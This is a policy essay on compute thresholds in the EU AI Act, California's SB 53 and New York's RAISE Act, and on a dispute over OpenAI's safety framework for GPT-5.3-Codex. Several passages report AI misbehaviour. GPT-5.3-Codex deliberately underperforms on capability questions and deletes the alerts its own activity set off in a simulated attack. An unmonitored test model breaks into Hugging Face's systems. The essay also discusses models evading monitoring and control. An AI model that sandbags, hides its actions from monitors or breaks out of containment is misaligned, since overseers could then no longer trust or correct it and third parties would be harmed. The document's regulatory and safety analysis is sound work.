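6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly four times the EU threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the same figure from the Austrian regulator RTR. With less text, a model of the same size would have stayed below the line.

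| Training tokens | Estimated compute for 405 billion parameters | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | No |
| 4 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 4.2 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

The model crosses the threshold at about 4.1 trillion training tokens. Nobody could tell a version trained on 4 trillion tokens from one trained on 4.2 trillion by using them, but any numerical limit separates some nearly identical cases. The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30 per cent in the estimate of computing power, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used slightly more than 10^25.

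Because the formula multiplies parameters by training data, a small model can have a higher compute figure than a larger one. In the guidelines' annex, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the figure for general-purpose models. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it. But under recital 98 of the Act, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. By parameter count alone, only the larger model would qualify.

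The formula also assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 using the total number of parameters, well above the EU threshold, but 3.3 × 10^24 using only the parameters active for each token, well below it. The lower figure is closer to the amount of computation actually performed, so using the total would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

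### When changing a model makes you its provider

Many companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative test is whether the change took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without meeting the test, although a company that used the same amount to train its own model would be presumed to have created a systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. That is a fair reason to relate the limit to the model's size, but it doesn't explain why a company should be able to do so much further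 training without meeting the test.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model that is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, so a company that doesn't know how much compute went into Llama would face a much lower limit than one that does. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticises the guidelines for not being specific about what counts as a "significant change".

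The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The threshold may miss some important modifications, because a developer can use very little computing power to undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this would leave the model's capabilities mostly unchanged. It could still change the model's systemic risk significantly, and the guidelines list such a change as a separate reason to treat the modifier as a provider.

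### The line in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. By the estimate above, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about 41 trillion training tokens to exceed this threshold, so Llama 3.1 405B falls below it, although it is above the European one.

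New York's RAISE Act originally used a test that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California had used the same two figures in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. The amended New York text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost criterion and adopts California's definition almost word for word. New York's governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

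| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Operations counted | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption, which the provider can contest | The model is a frontier model |
| Powerful model below it | The Commission can still designate it | Not a frontier model |
| Further test for the heaviest duties | None | Developer's revenue above $500 million |

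Pinsent Masons quote the AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation, which covers only operations on floating-point numbers. A developer that managed to train a model largely with integer (whole-number) arithmetic could therefore argue that most of its operations didn't count in the EU. The American wording rules out that argument because it includes integer operations.

More importantly, the AI Act uses compute as evidence of capability, whereas the states use it to define the models they cover. In California, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it turns out to be useless, while a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 is not. This makes the state definitions easier to apply but gives regulators no way to correct obvious mistakes.

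California and New York reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, for developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York previously defined these "large" developers by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The revenue threshold spares small firms some paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are, because a start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model and escape those duties.

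### The case for counting operations

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that training compute correlates with what models can do, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. No other measure they considered had all these advantages.

Compute is useful as an early measure because developers budget for it before training, whereas a test can show that a model is dangerous only once the model exists. For example, a company might plan to rent 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and run them at 40 per cent of that speed for 70 days. Multiplying these figures, with the time converted to seconds, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the estimate for Llama. The company can tell before it starts that it will cross the EU threshold on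 the nineteenth day. The AI Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so the deadline may fall before training begins.

A compute figure is also hard to dispute because it can be calculated in two ways, from the chips used or from the model's size and training data. A company that wanted to report a false figure would have to make both sets of records match it. Capability test results are easier to dispute because they depend on the tester's skill and effort.

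A compute threshold is also cheap to check. Most software companies could never afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, so they don't have to hire anyone to prove that their models are harmless. The Commission considered alternatives to compute, but Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that the Commission's AI Office thought benchmarks "too immature" to classify general-purpose models reliably.

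Heim and Koessler want compute used as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but they don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs. The AI Act mostly uses compute this way, because crossing its compute threshold leads to evaluation and risk assessment. If the filter wrongly picks out a harmless model, its provider has to do some unnecessary testing, which is a tolerable expense for a company that could afford the training.

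### What the count misses

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than twenty times as many parameters, because better data and methods made up for its smaller size. She suggests thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

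Part of her case depends on what compute is meant to measure. If a law is aimed at an absolute danger, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for that ability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years, far below the American threshold. California SB 53 (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

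The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" as matching the most advanced models of the day, but it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has them. As leading companies spend more on training, this fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models that are no longer among the most advanced. An efficient new model could still match the leading ones while staying below the threshold, but its developer would have to outdo competitors that have the same new methods and more chips.

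Since Hooker wrote, developers have found ways to improve a model's results after training. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often solve harder problems when they can write more. A model that fails a task with a thousand tokens of working may succeed with a hundred thousand, but its training compute is the same in both cases. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts only computing used to improve a model before deployment. This includes the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so the laws cover that training but not the extra computing used when customers run the model.

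Distillation is a more direct way to stay under the threshold. A developer uses a large "parent" model to train a smaller "student", often on text the parent generates. Suppose a parent with 400 billion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train and generates a trillion tokens for a student. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP in all. If the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, including the parent's, that adds 1.8 × 10^24. Under the guidelines the student's total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, because the parent's own training doesn't count. This exclusion makes some sense, since counting the parent's training would make a small transcription model look like a systemic risk just because a large model was used to train it. But the total may then leave out most of the computing that made the student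 capable.

GPT-5 is the clearest recent exception to the pattern that more capable models take more compute to train. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the later and generally more capable model. This conclusion rests on Epoch's estimates, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. OpenAI had found that, at the time, extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model improved performance more than making the model bigger. If two such models fell on either side of California's 10^26 threshold, the law would cover only the less capable one.

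As the title shows, Epoch didn't expect this to last, because reinforcement learning also takes more compute as companies expand it. The finding is good evidence that compute can rank two similar models in the wrong order, but much weaker evidence against a filter that only has to distinguish the leading models from those trained with a hundredth of the compute. It would be a serious problem for a legislature that used compute to judge which of two leading models was more dangerous, but a coarse filter can tolerate a few mistakes if somebody has the power to correct them.

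### Rebuttal, designation and a new number

One of the AI Act's three ways to correct the 10^25 presumption allows a provider above the threshold to argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and whether it is among the most advanced at the time. A provider with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 would therefore have a better chance of succeeding today than when lawmakers chose the threshold.

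A provider can't escape the category by pointing to safety measures, such as its model's refusal of dangerous requests. The Commission considers that such a model still poses the risk and that the refusals are a way of managing it, so the classification still depends on capability. The procedure is tied to the notification, so it doesn't obviously help a provider whose model was advanced at that time but has since fallen behind.

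The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the compute, benchmark results, and how many businesses and other users the model has. Designation could therefore cover a distilled model that performed as well as its teacher. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

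Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks, when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California considered a similar power for its own law, which would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the bill covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed that power and instead asked the state's technology department for annual recommendations. In New York, a new office must report each year from January 2028 and may recommend changes to the Act.

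The EU's threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, although the Omnibus had just amended other parts of the Act. There is no public sign that the Commission had designated a model below the threshold or accepted a provider's rebuttal by October 2026, though it has been able to do both since August 2025. It could have accepted a rebuttal privately, because it keeps providers' information confidential.

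The enforcement system is still new. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the 60-member scientific panel had first met by the time the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing their replies in October, and the requests did not mean that any of the companies had broken the rules.

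## Long-range autonomy in OpenAI's safety framework and California's SB 53

California's SB 53 identifies the models it covers by computing power, but largely lets the biggest developers decide what to do about them. Each of these developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it will prevent catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Whether a company has broken the law can therefore depend on wording it wrote for its own staff.

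In February 2026, a few weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, critics accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguard applied only to models with "long-range autonomy", which it had no reliable way to measure.

### How a company's own words become enforceable

SB 53 requires developers to implement their safety protocols as well as disclose them, and California's Attorney General enforces it, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 puts the civil penalties at up to $1 million, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that they could run into millions, depending on how serious a violation is and how long it lasts. The law also prohibits misleading statements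 about compliance.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write their safety frameworks vaguely. Suppose a developer writes "we will test every model for hacking ability before release" and then releases one untested. This would have been a broken promise before 2026 too, but now the Attorney General can seek a penalty for it. If the developer had written "we will test models where appropriate", the Attorney General would first have to show that a test was appropriate.

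Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 requires very little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. He has a point, because OpenAI could have reworded its framework before releasing the model that caused the dispute.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This threshold is much higher than California's. An accident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but not as severe harm under the framework.

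OpenAI watches three "Tracked Categories" most closely: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also requires them while it develops a Critical model. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

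Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report sets out the planned protections and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Before SB 53, this meant nobody outside the company could overrule its reading of an unclear sentence in the framework.

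The framework also has "Research Categories" for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. One of those criteria is that OpenAI can measure the capability. Long-range autonomy is a Research Category. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. This includes being able to trick people if the attack requires it.

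An earlier version of the framework had a single category called "Model Autonomy". OpenAI split it into long-range autonomy, self-improvement, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself, but tracked only self-improvement because it thought it did not yet understand the other risks well enough. The new definition of long-range autonomy covers much more than how long a model can work. For example, if a coding agent spends six hours building a website alone, this shows that it can work without direction, but not that it could carry out a cyberattack.

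### Where the framework mentions autonomy

The dispute is about safeguards against "misalignment", where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, rather than safeguards against misuse by the model's users. The framework deals with misalignment and autonomy in four places.

| Passage | What it contains | Role of long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity, risk column | A model that can bypass sandboxes or monitoring could stop OpenAI from managing all its other risks | The danger arises "in conjunction with" it |
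| High cybersecurity, safeguards column | OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Not mentioned |
| Long-range autonomy, "Potential response" column | OpenAI requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category | The subject of the row |
| Appendix on misaligned models | OpenAI can show that the risk is low enough by establishing one or more claims | Lack of autonomy is one of the claims |

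A sandbox is a sealed-off environment where a model can run code. "Internal deployment" means OpenAI's own employees use the model, possibly long before customers get it.

The appendix lists five claims OpenAI can argue about a model: that it can't carry out tasks autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions reliably, that people and other AI systems would catch its harmful actions in time, or that restricted permissions leave it unable to do harm. OpenAI would support the first claim with evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously in the way the definition describes.

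### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It also noted that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, because readers might think every model with High cyber capability needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions of the framework.

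The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated its framework, and therefore SB 53, because OpenAI didn't appear to have the required safeguards. The system card gives this claim some support. OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of its coding models for five months, but it reviewed the activity afterwards, so it couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, so it needed more than this monitoring if the framework required such a report.

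Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected OpenAI's explanation of the wording. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote after reading the documents. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt about the rules before the release. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

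### Which reading fits the framework?

The wording of the safeguards column, which contains the requirements, favours the critics. The requirement about misalignment applies only to "large-scale internal deployment", but it has no condition about autonomy. Whoever wrote that limit could easily have added "if the model has long-range autonomy".

OpenAI has a good argument from the table's layout. The column heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the neighbouring column. The two risks there are that hackers might use the model to launch more attacks and that the model itself might get around OpenAI's controls. Misalignment safeguards mainly address the second risk, which the table describes as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Someone reading across the row could reasonably apply that condition to the safeguards too.

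The row on long-range autonomy can support either side. Read alone, its instruction would require a misalignment report for any High model, including one that was highly capable in chemistry but couldn't act by itself. It makes more sense as a description of what OpenAI will do once a High model also has long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's reading. But the framework might also treat cybersecurity as a special case, because a model that is good at hacking could break the controls meant to contain it. In that case, High cyber models would always need the safeguards, and other High models would need them only if they also had long-range autonomy.

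The appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. If the duty to have misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever meet it by showing that a model lacks autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the appendix is only illustrative, or that a model might be able to carry out one kind of attack alone but not another. Still, the appendix's list is much easier to understand if the duty applies whether or not a model has long-range autonomy, and showing that a model lacks autonomy is one way to meet it.

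The safeguard is meant to stop a model from escaping OpenAI's control or sabotaging its work. A company that wanted protection in time would sensibly base the requirement on cyber capability, which was at least a Tracked Category with tests. The objection is that a model that loses track of its plan after ten minutes probably can't escape or sabotage anything, so guarding against it would waste effort. Such a model would resemble Fuller's sleeping passenger, who fits the words of a rule aimed at somebody else. But OpenAI can know that such a model is harmless only if it can measure long-range autonomy.

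The critics seem to have the better reading, mainly because of the safeguards column and the appendix, but Calvin goes too far in denying that the framework is ambiguous. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review online by September 2025, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. It noted in a footnote that it was "not clear" whether those safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The reviewer noticed this problem months before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking the law. That supports OpenAI's claim that the text is ambiguous, but it also suggests that OpenAI could have found and fixed the problem much sooner.

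### Could the model work alone?

Even if OpenAI is right about the condition, its position also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as the TerminalBench benchmark. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, and noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

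According to the same system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, observed the model making meaningful progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. The model was still finding new results after processing at least 50 million tokens.

OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion. Given 16 attempts at each of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 12 of the attacks at least once. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

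None of this shows that the model met OpenAI's definition. The government's testers included cybersecurity experts, and the system card doesn't specify how much direction they gave. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model and found that it solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage scenarios. In other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. The model doesn't seem very autonomous if it keeps stopping to ask for help, though a simple program could probably have restarted it without a person.

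A bigger difficulty for OpenAI is that its definitions of High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy overlap. A model can be High in cybersecurity because it can automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex can do this. The framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs. A model could meet the first definition without meeting the second, because the operation could be short, or a person could choose the target and approve the plan. But it is strange to be unsure whether a model can automate a whole attack and yet fairly confident that it can't carry one out alone.

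Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities. This makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Apollo also found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research. It warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do, which would include a claim that a model lacks long-range autonomy.

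### Who has to prove it?

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. It treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, even though it had no definitive evidence about that either.

The difference arose because OpenAI had set thresholds for three cyber tests but none for long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three cyber tests, while no result on autonomy could have triggered the same caution. But this means that OpenAI was more careful about the capability it had tests for than about the one it understood less well.

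The two readings of the framework differ most when nobody knows whether a model has long-range autonomy. If this were known, they would lead to much the same result.

| What the tests show | If every High cyber model needs the safeguards | If only those with long-range autonomy need them |
|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | OpenAI must provide protection | OpenAI must provide protection |
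| The model lacks it | OpenAI can meet the requirement with the test results | OpenAI has no duty |
| Nobody can tell | OpenAI must rely on something else, such as restricted permissions | OpenAI has no duty unless someone proves autonomy |

In an ordinary civil case, the Attorney General would have to prove that a company broke the law. On OpenAI's reading, that would include proving that the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI says no robust test exists. OpenAI would be better protected until it developed one. Without the autonomy condition, the Attorney General would have an easier case, and OpenAI would have to supply the evidence that its model couldn't act alone.

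Putting the burden of proof on the company also has drawbacks. Since a model's failure on tests can't rule out a capability, OpenAI could never prove the absence of long-range autonomy beyond doubt, and requiring it to do so would make the condition meaningless. A harsh penalty might also discourage the caution that OpenAI showed about cybersecurity, and lead a company in the same position to conclude that its model wasn't High.

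The burden should probably fall on OpenAI, which chose the term, has the best access to the model, and can use other protections if it can't settle the question. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, for similar reasons. But they are more reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, so OpenAI might still win a case about penalties even if its critics read the framework correctly.

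OpenAI could avoid much of this by choosing a proxy in advance. It might treat a model as having long-range autonomy if the model completes half of a set of ten-hour tasks without help. This test would include some harmless models and might miss some dangerous ones, but OpenAI and the Attorney General would both know the result before release. The public would also need to see the result. As AI Lab Watch pointed out, OpenAI promised to publish its evaluations for the Tracked Categories but made no such promise about long-range autonomy.

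### A new legal document without the old phrase

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it declares the document to be its framework for the purposes of SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the new document dealt with specific legal obligations.

Neither the term "long-range autonomy" nor the rule about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment appears in it. Instead, it says that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and adapts them to a model's capabilities and use. The Attorney General would find it much harder to show that a company had broken this promise than that it had broken the rule. The promise also covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

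Autonomy now appears mainly in a set of three tiers for "loss of control". A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, can work autonomously for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading human control. A model that could work alone for a month but wasn't good at hiding its actions might therefore not qualify. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

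The new document improves on the old one in some respects. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, so it covers smaller disasters. As an example of OpenAI's safety margins, it also notes that the company has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But this example doesn't commit OpenAI to doing the same for autonomy.

OpenAI can fairly say that a document meant to satisfy several laws has to be more general than an internal manual. A lawyer might also argue that the older framework still has some legal force, because OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices. That argument is weaker because OpenAI specifically named the newer one as its framework under SB 53.

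### From autonomy to tool use

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

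On 18 August OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI's word was "evolve". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. This exposes another gap in the disputed safeguard, which applied to "large-scale internal deployment". A test of an unreleased model might not count as deployment, so even the critics' reading might not have required protection for that test.

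OpenAI's new rules depend less on judgments about autonomy. The company now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. It requires monitoring whenever Astra, a more advanced model, uses tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

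An engineer can check a model's access to tools much more easily than its long-range autonomy. The new test is too broad, because even a calculator counts as a tool. Somebody also still has to decide which models are as capable as Sol. But the rule can apply before a model has shown that it can act alone for a long time.

OpenAI still used the old framework in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, to designate Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes monitoring for all internal deployments that use tools. It also introduces "safety cases" and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. By early December, ten months after promising to clarify the wording, OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the Preparedness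 Framework.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common standards that would require a company to prove it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set capability limit. They leave open how to enforce these standards.

The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and can miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the company, as OpenAI's critics wanted in February, but a company could still have trouble proving whether its model was within the limit.

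### Was the Hugging Face break-in a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The California State Assembly's analysis lists four kinds of incident:

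1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

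The Hugging Face incident probably doesn't count as a loss of control under SB 53, because nothing reported about it suggests that it injured anyone. It also seems to have fallen far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In ordinary English, though, a company has lost control of a model that breaks into another company's computers during a test. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the requirement of death or injury. Without them, OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that it hadn't lost control.

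The remaining category, deception, doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers test models by deliberately tempting them to deceive. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex deleted the alerts that its own activity had set off, though these were part of the simulation and not OpenAI's real monitoring. If developers had to report every such result, they might run fewer tests.

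The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A cybersecurity test is designed to make a model hack a practice target, which doesn't necessarily include deceiving the developer or attacking a real company. On a narrow reading, the exception wouldn't excuse OpenAI from reporting the Hugging Face incident. On a broader reading, anything that happened during the test would be within its "context". Developers then wouldn't have to report many of the incidents that regulators most need to hear about, since dangerous behaviour will often appear in testing first. The narrow reading seems better because the exception refers to a particular behaviour.

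But the exception matters only if the model deceived OpenAI. Breaking out of a sandbox subverts a control, but a model can do this without deceiving anyone. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the model, so there may have been little monitoring to subvert. A developer that watches its models closely is therefore more likely to have a reportable incident than one that doesn't, which gives developers a reason to monitor less. The final text adds that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which gives the developer another ground for deciding that an incident falls outside the definition.

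In its August post, OpenAI called the break-in the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" but did not say whether it was a critical safety incident under SB 53. Under its governance framework, the company first decides whether an event meets its own broader definition of an "AI safety incident", and then whether the law requires a report. Any report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public might not be able to see it.

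A developer that files a report must explain why the event qualifies and say whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. These requirements don't apply when a developer decides not to report an event. California could ask for a short explanation in those cases too, at least when a model has broken into somebody else's computers.

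## Capability thresholds that compare a model with a person

OpenAI had no agreed test for long-range autonomy, so nobody could show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it. For several other dangers, AI developers have set thresholds in advance, and many of these compare the model with a person. Under these thresholds, a model needs new safeguards when, for example, it can do a certain kind of researcher's job or lets a beginner do what previously took an expert.

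METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares documents from twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists capability thresholds among the elements the documents share.

### Why developers use a human yardstick

A comparison with people is more useful than a biology test score for deciding whether a model is safe to release. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives meaningful help to "novices", people with a basic technical background, in creating known biological threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The High threshold is about how many people could do harm, since there are many more novices than experts, and the Critical threshold is about how bad the harm could be.

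Comparisons with people also stay useful for longer than benchmarks. Once models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better. This is less of a problem when a model is compared with a person doing a job, because a job has no fixed set of questions.

Thresholds that compare a model with a person are mainly used for AI research. Developers worry that a model able to do this research would help them build a stronger model, which would do it even faster. New dangers could then appear before anyone knew how to detect them. Research progress has no natural unit, but managers at an AI company have a fair idea of what a junior researcher can do in a month.

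Comparing a model with a person is difficult because people vary and get faster with better tools. OpenAI deals with this by comparing how its researchers work now with how they worked in 2024. If each year's model made them 30 per cent more productive than the year before, no single year's gain would look dramatic, but after four years they would be getting nearly three times as much done as at the start. A fixed baseline shows the cumulative gain, but it becomes harder to apply every year because fewer people remember how long work took without the tools.

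### Three ways to compare a model with a researcher

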